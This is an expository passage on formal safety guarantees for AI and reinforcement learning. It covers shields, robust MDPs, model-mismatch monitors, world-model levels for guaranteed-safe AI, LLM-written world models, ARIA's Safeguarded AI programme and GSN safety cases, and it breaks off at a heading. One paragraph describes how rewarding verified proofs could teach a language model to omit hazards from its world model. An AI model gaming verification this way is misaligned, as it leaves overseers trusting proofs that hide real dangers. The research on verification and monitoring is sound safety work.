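Feng and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks. An unshielded agent crashed about 111 times on average while it learned to shuttle a train over a hill, and about 987 times while it learned to avoid another aircraft. The shielded agents never crashed, during training or afterwards. In the aircraft task, the shielded agent earned almost as much reward as the unshielded one (6.6 against 6.7), but its reward fell to 4.5 when the researchers switched off updates to the model. These results support the proofs and the code, since the simulated environments were compatible with the models, but they don't show whether a particular railway line is compatible with its model.

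### Several candidate models

An earlier approach, from *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), lets the expert write down several models when it isn't clear which one is right. Each model has its own controller and its own machine-checked safety proof. A tool called ModelPlex then derives two run-time checks for each model. The *controller monitor* checks whether the verified controller could have chosen a proposed action in the current state. The *model monitor* checks whether the model's equations could have produced the change of state that followed.

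The agent starts with all the candidate models. After each action, it discards every candidate whose model monitor fails, then chooses only among actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining candidates.

In the earlier example, the train is travelling at 20 m/s. Suppose there are three candidate models, in which the brakes deliver 80%, 100% or 120% of the commanded 1 m/s². The stopping distances are 250, 200 and 167 m, so at first the train has to keep 250 m clear. If it brakes lightly and slows at exactly the commanded rate, this rules out the other two candidates, and 200 m is enough. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of the algorithm that prefers safe actions that, like this one, rule out models and so relax the restrictions.

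The safety theorem requires the initial set to contain an accurate model, meaning one that has a valid proof and whose equations allow everything the environment does. The accurate model never fails its own monitor, so the agent never discards it. Every action the agent takes therefore passes that model's controller monitor, and the model's proof shows that the next state is safe. The theorem also requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. This can fail if, for example, one candidate requires a swerve to the left and another a swerve to the right.

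If the brakes deliver only 60%, the train needs 333 m to stop, which is more than any of the three candidates reserves. A light touch of the brakes would then rule out all three. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. Similarly, any component satisfies a contract whose assumptions contradict each other. A real system would need a separate rule for an empty set of models, such as braking at once.

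The method therefore depends on how well the expert can predict how a model might be wrong. To help, Fulton and Platzer provide edits that change a model and its proof together. For instance, one edit adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

The first test of the method was adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the one in front. An unknown factor, which changed from one episode to the next, multiplied the effect of each command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model, and it earned more reward. In the second test, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step into a crosswalk. The agent restored the full set of candidate models when it moved from one subtask to the next. In both tests,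 the researchers knew how the environment could behave and made sure the candidate set covered it.

### Probabilities estimated from data

An expert may be able to write equations for a train but not for how often a robot slips. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes this kind of uncertainty. It consists of states, actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states, and somebody has to supply the probabilities.

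The simplest way is to count. Suppose a warehouse robot crosses a wet patch 200 times in trials and slips twice, which gives an estimated slip rate of 0.01. A shift requires five crossings, and the specification allows a probability of slipping of at most 0.05 per shift. According to the estimate, the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.049,

so a shield built on it would permit all five crossings.

But a robot with a true slip rate of 0.02 would also have a nearly one-in-four chance of slipping at most twice in 200 crossings, and its risk per shift would be 0.096. The 95% upper confidence bound for 2 slips in 200 crossings is about 0.031. At that rate, five crossings carry a risk of about 0.15, three times the allowed risk.

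Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from such limits. They estimate an interval for every probability and combine the intervals into a *robust MDP*, which assumes the worst case within them. Their intervals are two-sided, so they are slightly wider. For the wet patch, the upper end is 0.036 and the risk over five crossings is 0.17.

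To compute the risk in a robust MDP, they assign each state s a number β(s), which is 1 if the state is unsafe. For all other states, the calculation uses the *worst-case Bellman operator*:

min over actions a of [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ].

Here P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions consistent with the data for action a in state s. The sum over possible next states s′ is the average risk after the action. An imagined adversary picks the distribution that maximizes this risk, and the agent then picks the action that minimizes this worst case. If applying the operator doesn't increase β in any state, then β(s) is an upper bound on the probability of a violation from s, provided the agent acts as safely as it can.

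The shield also has to keep track of risks the agent has already taken. It does this with a *violation budget*, which starts at the permitted probability of violation. An action is allowed only if the worst-case average of the budget after it is no more than the budget before it. For the robot, a slip uses up a budget of 1, and y is the budget left if it doesn't slip:

0.036 × 1 + 0.964 × y ≤ 0.05, so y ≤ 0.0145.

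That is too little for a second crossing, which needs at least 0.036. The shield therefore allows one crossing and sends the robot by a dry route on the other four trips. With the point estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.036, the budget would cover exactly five crossings.

More data would let the robot do more, but the amount needed depends heavily on the true slip rate. If the rate is 0.005, about 1,500 trial crossings would typically bring the upper limit low enough to permit all five. If it is 0.01, about 900,000 would be needed, because the true risk of 0.049 is so close to the maximum allowed.

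Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the specification, provided that the true probabilities all lie in the estimated sets. The confidence level is the probability that they do. Being 95% confident about a whole model with 1,000 uncertain transitions requires 99.995% confidence in each, which raises the upper limit for the wet patch to about 0.075 and the risk of five crossings to about 0.32. The confidence level is separate from the limit on violations. With 95% confidence and a limit of 0.05, the overall probability of a violation could be almost 0.10, because the data will be misleading in up to 5% of cases, and the limit may not hold in those cases.

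No number of trials can show that something never happens. The theorem therefore requires a person to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

The experiments used six simulated environments: two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence to 0.95. Wherever they could build a robust shield, it met the required safety probability. With few samples, they sometimes couldn't build one because the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the safety requirement, as in a version of Pac-Man with slippery moves. Shields built on point estimates earned high rewards but often violated the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

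Each safety rate comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. By the 3/N rule of thumb, even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below about 0.067. The limit for ordinary Pac-Man was 0.05, so evidence that the shield meets it has to come from the proof. The samples also came from a simulator, so the proof covers the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those of a real floor.

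### Models that software generates or revises

Many people who train agents have never written a formal model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes a shield from a model and attaches it to standard training software. It also provides MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds, and a tool that generates their models from the simulated environment's definition. The generated models are readable, but a user can build and run a shield without looking at one. For any other environment, the user still has to write the model.

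Even when the model is generated, the user supplies a safety property, a threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The library calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky one. In Pranger and Könighofer's sample code, the threshold is 0.05 and the calculation covers the next 15 steps.

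The shield applies its threshold separately at each step, so "threshold = 0.05" does not mean that at most 5% of runs end in harm. Suppose an action has a 0.05 chance of immediate harm and is otherwise harmless. The shield lets the agent repeat it, and after 20 times the probability of harm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A violation budget would prevent this, because each risky action would reduce the risk allowed for later ones.

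Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use a shield that ignores past risk, and find that the number of steps it looks ahead can greatly affect safety. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but carries a small risk at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the lookahead was at least 100 steps.

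Their main subject is an agent that has no simulator it can set to any chosen state, so it has to gather data while it acts. A person supplies the graph of possible transitions, and the software estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. By default, it re-estimates the model and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

This creates a difficulty that doesn't arise when all the data are collected beforehand. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show the action is safe. An optimistic shield would use the 10% and allow it. Brorholt and colleagues use the robust shield by default, but on 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, and has no protection from the shield.

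The statistical guarantee is also weaker. Of the three methods compared for estimating probabilities, only one has a guarantee for a finite amount of data, and it isn't the default. All three converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition infinitely often, but that doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are during, for example, the first thousand episodes.

In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The exception in the final results was a task in which an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. With a threshold of 0.05, 8.3% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early on and flies it often, so the risk estimates for that route become precise. Rarely tried alternatives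 look worse because their intervals are wide, so the shield keeps the agent on the familiar route. More frequent updates increased the share of unsafe episodes, from 7.0% with an update every 2,000 episodes to 12.9% with one every 250.

### Detecting a mismatch during operation

All these guarantees depend on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking it while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer's model monitors do this for models that specify what can happen. They are less useful for checking probabilities, because a slip is possible whether the slip rate is 0.01 or 0.03.

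Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, treat the model as a forecaster and keep its score. ("Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes.) Before each step, the monitor takes the model's probabilities for the next state, and afterwards it compares them with what happened. One of the scores they use is the Brier score,

Σ (predicted probability − outcome)²,

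where the outcome is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The monitor reports the average score so far with an interval around it. With a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run, so an operator can look at it as often as they like. This holds even if the environment changes over time.

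An average score means little by itself, so a second version of the monitor compares the model with a reference model. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight standard benchmark systems, using models they had corrupted and the correct probabilities as the reference. When they inverted the probabilities, so that unlikely events became likely, the monitor identified the reference as better after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they added a little random noise instead, it took 71 to 105 observations on five of the systems and had not identified either model as better after 1,000 on the other three.

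Errors in the probabilities of rare events are much harder to detect. If the slip rate is 0.01 in the model and 0.03 in reality, the expected Brier scores differ by 2 × (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0008. Henzinger and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval narrow enough to show that difference only after nearly 90,000 crossings, including about 2,600 slips. They also offer a weighted version, in which the user can give more weight to the states and outcomes that matter for safety, but they have no general method for choosing the weights.

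Henzinger and colleagues state that a monitor can assess only the model's record so far. If the warehouse vehicle whose developer assumed a dry floor has already made 10,000 stops, one bad prediction in the wet aisle can change its average Brier score by at most 0.0002. A model monitor of Fulton and Platzer's kind would detect the mismatch at once, since braking at 2 m/s² is impossible in a model where the rate is always 4, but it too can do so only after the vehicle has braked. This is useful if the mismatch first appears when nothing is at stake, for example if the vehicle tests its brakes as it enters each aisle. It is too late if the vehicle's first stop on the wet floor is for a worker 4 m ahead.

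### State variables and changing conditions

In each of these methods, a person or a tool has to decide what counts as a state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' Pac-Man shield tracks the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost but ignores the coins. This reduces the model to 4,624 states, whereas the coins alone have up to 2²⁸ arrangements. Leaving the coins out is safe because they don't affect the ghost. For a real system, someone has to argue that each omitted variable can also be left out safely, and the data may not reveal a mistake.

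Suppose the patch on the warehouse floor is wet only on some days, and the model has no variable for wetness. Of the 200 trial crossings, 160 were on dry days and 40 on wet days, and both slips happened on wet days. The slip rate on wet days was 2 in 40, or 0.05, which is above the upper limit of 0.036 that the robust shield used. That limit was calculated correctly for the mix of days in the trials. But on a wet day, a single crossing uses up the whole permitted risk for the shift, and the shield would still allow it.

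Most of the methods also assume that the environment behaves the same way throughout. Brorholt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm never restores a discarded candidate, so if the train's brakes wear down from 100% to 80%, the model that has become accurate has already been discarded. Feng and colleagues allow an unknown quantity to vary along the track, but the function that describes it has to stay fixed during a run. The robust MDP allows more change, since its adversary may choose different probabilities at every step, but only within limits that come from past data.

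People and other agents are especially likely to break this assumption, because they respond to what the system does. The ghost in the Pac-Man experiments heads towards Pac-Man with probability 0.4, no matter how Pac-Man plays. Drivers who become more aggressive around an autonomous car don't follow fixed probabilities.

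## World models for guarantees about general AI systems

An expert can list everything that matters about a train's brakes or a Pac-Man ghost, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that plans a company's deliveries, orders its stock and answers its customers, because the list would have to cover everything that matters about the customers too. Dalrymple and colleagues still want guarantees for such systems. In their design, the AI system proposes an output, such as a plan, a program or a molecule, which takes effect only if a verifier establishes that it meets the specification in the world model. As with a shield, which checks single actions in much the same way, the AI system itself doesn't need to be verified, so most of the difficulty lies in the world model.

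In their broad formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set has one member, the modeller has put a probability on everything. A larger set allows for things the modeller can't put a probability on. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verified score lies in "some permissible set". The definition doesn't specify who chooses the model or the permissible set.

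### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table's last column adds what a reader would have to trust.

| Level | World model | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code | That the training data resemble the place of use |
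| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Predictions whose basis nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written | The generator and the choice of test models |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full | The experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The physics, and measurements of the starting conditions |
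| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The proof and the specification |

Average accuracy is a poor guide to a learned simulator's reliability once a planner searches it for good plans, even though the high accuracy of many simulators makes Level 1 tempting. Suppose a simulator is right about 99.9% of plans and wrongly rates the rest as safe and highly profitable. A plan picked at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. A planner that compares 5,000 plans and takes the one rated most profitable has a 99% chance of finding at least one bad plan, and will then choose it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, lists this among the main ways prediction errors become unsafe decisions. It proposes counting an error as "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which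 plans are feasible or which is safest. By this definition, a small error in one braking distance can matter more than a blurred pixel, because it can reverse the ranking of two plans.

Learned models can also discard facts that safety depends on. Some learn only what helps to predict reward, and Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for that purpose but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A simulator trained to predict delivery times in the warehouse could fail to distinguish wet aisles from dry ones if the vehicle had rarely braked hard in either.

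Levels 2 and 3 require causal models because a guarantee is about what happens when the system acts. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. To assure a vehicle's safety, engineers need to know what would happen if visibility got worse or a sensor degraded while everything else stayed the same, and they can't infer this from the correlation.

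At Level 4, even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Somebody has to measure those facts or infer them from data. Level 5 works for claims about a program's outputs, but the example of frictionless floors showed that it does not work for claims about collisions.

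A single system can combine models of different rigor, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. A guarantee that nobody gets hurt depends on both, so readers should trust it no more than they trust the looser one.

### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection, because an accurate one would amount to a general AI system. They therefore use a *nondeterministic* model, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. This model needs no theory of why people do things, and an auditor only has to judge whether the set leaves out anything people might do.

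Allowing for more possible behaviour in the world model makes a system less useful, and the warehouse vehicle shows how quickly. On a dry floor, with its 0.5 s reaction time and 4 m/s² of braking, the vehicle can travel at 4 m/s if a person who appears 4 m ahead stands still. If that person may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s, the vehicle has to keep below about 2.7 m/s. If they may run at up to 6 m/s, the limit is about 0.5 m/s, an eighth of the original speed. If a running person may first appear 3 m away, no speed is low enough, because they can cover those 3 m before the brakes engage.

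The company could make the set smaller by installing a barrier that keeps people out of the aisle. A sign that forbids running wouldn't justify the same change to the model, because people can ignore signs.

As a compromise, the set can also include behaviours with their own probabilities. Suppose that people in the model walk, except that in at most one encounter in 10,000 somebody runs. At 2.7 m/s, with 200 encounters a day, the guarantee then allows up to one collision about every 50 days. The vehicle is useful again, but the guarantee now depends on somebody's estimate of how often people run during the night shift.

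For an AI system that gives advice, the world model would have to cover whatever a reader might do with an answer. Even a train timetable could help someone plan a robbery, so a specification that forbids all harm would forbid the timetable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that ruling out harmful advice would take a very detailed world model. They consider instead requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

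### A distribution over models

When nobody is sure which world model is right, a developer can keep several and weight them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that starts with a *prior*, meaning a weight for each theory of the world, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so a neural network would approximate it, and the approximation should improve with more computation. They refer readers to a fuller treatment by Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors.

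Suppose an AI system that schedules warehouse traffic plans to send a vehicle down an aisle at full speed. The probability of a collision in the next hour is 0.000001 if the floor is dry, 0.001 if it is damp and 0.2 if it is oily. The company will accept a collision probability of at most 0.01. The developer gives these three theories about the floor weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the weighted average is about 0.002 and the plan is allowed. The warehouse manager, who has seen forklifts drip, gives them weights of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, so the average is about 0.06 and the plan is forbidden.

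Averaging can hide a serious risk behind a low weight. A more cautious rule forbids a plan if *any* theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm, and the mathematics of Bayesian updating provides a bound for this rule. Let π be the prior weight of the true theory, wᵢ the current weight of theory i, and hᵢ the probability of harm it predicts for the plan. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

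true probability of harm ≤ max { hᵢ : wᵢ ≥ δπ }.

By Bayes' rule, the true theory's weight can fall from π to below δπ only if the data are more than 1/δ times as likely under the weighted mixture of all the theories as under the true one. When the true theory generates the data, that ratio is never negative and has an expected value of 1, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory therefore usually stays on the list of plausible theories, and when it does, the maximum is at least as high as the harm the true theory predicts.

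The choice of prior matters little when there is relevant evidence. Since nobody knows which theory is true, each person has to set π to the smallest weight in their own prior. With δ = 0.05, the developer drops the oily theory when its weight falls below 0.0005, and the manager drops it below 0.005. If a hard stop is three times as likely to go well on a floor without oil as on an oily one, the developer needs three successful hard stops to drop the theory and the manager needs five. But if the vehicle only ever brakes gently, its stops look the same on every floor, so the weights never change and the cautious rule forbids the plan under either prior.

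The bound depends on π being greater than zero, so the prior has to include the true theory. Suppose oil appears only when a compressor overheats, and none of the three theories mentions a compressor. The system will become confident in whichever theory fits best so far, and the bound will not apply. Whoever writes the list of theories therefore determines which possibilities the guarantee covers.

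A developer could try to include every theory that a computer program can express, halving a theory's starting weight for each additional bit of length. A theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would then start with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰. To avoid discarding a true theory of that length, the rule has to keep very improbable theories on its list. A dangerous theory that starts at 1% would then stay on the list until about 98 separate observations had each halved its odds. The system could collect that many observations about a wet floor, but not about a catastrophe that can happen only once. Even this prior depends on somebody's choice, because the programming language affects which theories are short.

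*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses a more modest use of many models, called safe policy improvement. A system replaces its current policy only if the new one is provably better under every model consistent with the data. This guarantees that changes won't make things worse than a policy whose record people already know, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. So far, the method needs a lot of data and works mainly for small, finite sets of states.

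### When the experts disagree

In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Level 3 requires domain experts to audit the model in full. They also say that regulators and the public should be able to see and challenge a developer's assumptions. The paper doesn't say who picks the experts or what happens if they disagree.

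This gap can decide the outcome. Imagine that an AI system proposes a new chemical for cleaning tanks, and three toxicologists estimate the probability that it seriously injures a worker within a year at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. Collective deliberation has set the limit at one in 1,000. If the proof has to hold in every expert's model, the third toxicologist's estimate is enough to rule the chemical out. The average of the three estimates is 0.0034, which also rules it out, but the median allows it. So does a weighted average if the third toxicologist gets less than about 9.5% of the weight and the others share the rest equally. All of these rules fit the framework, which permits a single model, a set or a distribution. The toxicologists may well agree about the limit, so more deliberation about it wouldn't settle their disagreement about the chemical.

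Of these rules, only the one requiring a proof in every expert's model gives a guarantee that holds for all three readers. That rule also gives the developer a reason to choose optimistic experts, so an independent body would have to choose the experts.

Some disagreements about values also become disagreements about the world model. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm using a "default utility", a number for how well things normally go. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the vehicle's new speed limit costs the night shift its bonus. The limit has harmed the workers if the default includes the bonus, but not if the default is basic pay. The definition treats the default as part of the model, so people who agree on every physical fact can still disagree about whether the specification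 holds.

### World models written by language models

Experts can't write a new world model for every situation a general AI system might meet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these world models as programs, which people could then read and audit. The resulting world models would be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited them.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues tested how faithful such models are. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, written descriptions of situations and asked for formal models with players, states, actions, probabilities and observations. The main results cover 410 first attempts in three groups: simple games, open-ended situations such as the allocation of scarce resources, and scenarios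 that depend on local culture.

The researchers had written reference models for the nine games. Of 135 generated models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The comparison ignores differences in naming and follows each model for three steps. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of coverage (the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces) and precision (the share of the generated model that the reference supports), so a perfect match scores 1. The average F1 was 0.366. For comparison, a model that reproduced all ten transitions in a reference and added 30 of its own would have a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

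In the games, the language models mostly added things. For a bidding game whose rules allowed only two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 produced a model with four bid levels and 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out, with coverage between 0.21 and 0.38. These situations have no unique correct model, so Djaffal and colleagues compared the output with lists of expected features and treat the scores as diagnostic.

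The omissions matter more for a safety guarantee because they make an abstraction unsound, while extra behaviour by the environment only makes the system more cautious. F1 penalises both equally, so a sound but very cautious model would get a low score. If the AI system is one of the bidders, the invented bids are also harmful, because a proof could rely on a move that the system can't make.

The cultural scenarios showed that a seemingly irrelevant detail can change the world model a language model produces. Each language model received every scenario twice, once with the country named and once without. For one workplace scenario, Llama 3.3 70B produced a chain of 16 states when the label was "USA (Native American)" and a model with 8 states when it was "India". Naming the country barely changed the scores on an automated checklist of required and forbidden content, so a reviewer with only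 the checklist would have missed the difference. Djaffal and colleagues haven't yet had people judge whether such changes are justified.

Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes a world model, a verifier checks it against the specification, and the language model revises it. The verifier's results could also serve as a training reward. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut that looks safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A world model without forklifts is easier to verify, so rewarding successful proofs could teach the language model to leave out such hazards. The loop also collects new experience from the environment, which would have to correct these omissions before anyone relied on the proof.

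### Which objections survive

A safety guarantee doesn't need a complete description of the world. Engineers already build adequate models for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating conditions, and a proof can still be valid if its model allows behaviours that never occur in reality. Critics of the proposal correctly point out that a proof is about symbols, and that no set of symbols completely captures the world where harm happens. Their objection is much stronger in open settings, where a model that allows enough behaviours to be safe may leave the AI system with nothing useful to do.

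A related objection is that the most serious harms are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on an entire human body. Defenders reply that a narrower claim is enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably can't make any pathogen on a list. That seems achievable, but it wouldn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, but their reply doesn't show how to build the model this would need.

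I think the most damaging criticism is that the argument that guarantees are *necessary* is about powerful, general AI systems, while the argument that they are *feasible* relies on closed, well-understood domains. Both arguments can be correct, but then guarantees will be available mainly where they are less needed. Defenders answer that many narrow guarantees could add up to a lot of protection, especially if they cover power grids and water supplies. I think that justifies the research, but it doesn't show that guarantees are feasible for systems that deal with people.

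Critics also doubted that AI would help in time. That doubt no longer holds for proofs, since AI agents now write machine-checked proofs of substantial software. It remains reasonable for world models, because few of the generated games matched their references.

A system with a guarantee still needs monitoring, contrary to another complaint, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and monitoring tests whether that model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup to take over if observations contradict the model, since one can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

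Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about models in general by arguing that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true, or that a proof needs fewer of them than a long trial under supervision. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no expert could audit, and an AI system with a poor model can also do serious damage.

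### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

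In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. In May 2026 Ammann, the current director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

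Cybersecurity suits the method because people designed most of what the model has to describe. Treating people as nondeterministic is also far less limiting there. A proof about a firewall can allow an attacker to send any message, since the firewall can discard the harmful ones, whereas a vehicle can't control what a pedestrian does. Dalrymple and colleagues note, however, that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

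The programme's research now includes the question of whose model counts. Ammann asks how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification, and wants proofs to remain useful when they pass from one organisation to another. On this view, a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs good reason to believe it describes the system actually on sale. Critics had raised the same difficulty, and Ammann lists it as an open problem.

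## How safety cases record and defend their assumptions

A vendor normally uses a safety case to argue that a proof's world model fits the place where the system will run. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have written safety cases for decades and have good ways to record assumptions. Recording them hasn't always been enough, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe can overlook signs that it isn't.

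### The world model in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A very small case for the warehouse vehicle might have five elements.

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The vehicle never hits a stationary person who first appears at least 4 m ahead |
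| C1 | Context | Aisles 1 to 12 of the warehouse, with the shelving as it stood in March |
| A1 | Assumption | The floor is dry, so the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s² |
| J1 | Justification | 4 m is the right distance to use, because the shelving hides nobody closer than that |
| Sn1 | Solution | The stopping-distance proof |

A goal is a claim, and a solution is a piece of evidence for it. A context specifies what the words in the claim refer to. An assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why the writer chose this goal or this way of arguing for it.

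No single element contains the whole world model. A1 gives the braking rate, C1 identifies the building the claim is about, and the vehicle's reaction time appears only inside the proof. J1 comments on the writer's choices and also contains a claim about the building. If someone moves the shelves in April, J1 may become false while A1 stays true, so a reviewer who checks only the elements labelled "assumption" will miss the problem.

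A manager who doubts A1 can ask the developer to turn it into a goal and support it, for instance with leak sensors under the pipes. The case then has to assume that the sensors work. Every safety case relies on some assumptions it doesn't support, and GSN shows which ones they are but not whether it is sensible to rely on them.

### Recording reasons for doubt

The five elements give reasons to believe the goal but none to doubt it. A *defeater* is a recorded reason why the argument may fail. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish defeaters by what they attack. "The vehicle hit someone in aisle 3 last week" attacks the claim itself. "The gauge in the brake test was faulty" attacks the evidence. "The brake test took place on dry concrete, and aisle 7 is wet" attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. A mismatch between world models usually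 produces a defeater like the one about aisle 7, where the test result is correct but conditions in the reader's warehouse differ from those in the test.

Some safety cases express confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) that the writer has eliminated out of the number identified. This score depends on who made the list. A developer who never thought about leaking pipes can eliminate ten defeaters out of ten and still leave that risk unaddressed.

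*Assurance 2.0*, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for defeaters a routine part of writing a case. It also restricts the kinds of step an argument may take. One permitted step, substitution, transfers a claim from one object to another, such as from a mathematical model of a vehicle to the vehicle itself. The writer must then state and support a side-claim that the two correspond in the respects that matter. Under this rule, the developer couldn't leave A1 as a bare assumption, because applying the proof to the real vehicle requires evidence about the real floor.

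Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. The writer lists any remaining doubts and argues that the risk they pose is negligible. This standard is very hard to meet for a warehouse, and harder still for an AI system whose uses nobody can list.

### Putting numbers on confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to help seriously with cyberattacks. Assigning a probability to each part of the argument proved difficult, but the attempt improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, the paper used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Language models took the place of the experts. This makes the procedure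 easy to repeat, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The paper also proposes ranking defeaters so that developers investigate the important ones first.

Even with good estimates for each premise, the chance that all of them are true remains very uncertain. Suppose an argument needs ten premises and each has a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they fail only together, it is 95%. In the worst case, where no two fail together, it is 50%. With twenty such premises, the range runs from 0 to 95%. How the premises depend on one another matters at least as much as the individual estimates, and it is harder to judge.

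These figures measure confidence in the argument, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is flawed.

### The Nimrod safety case

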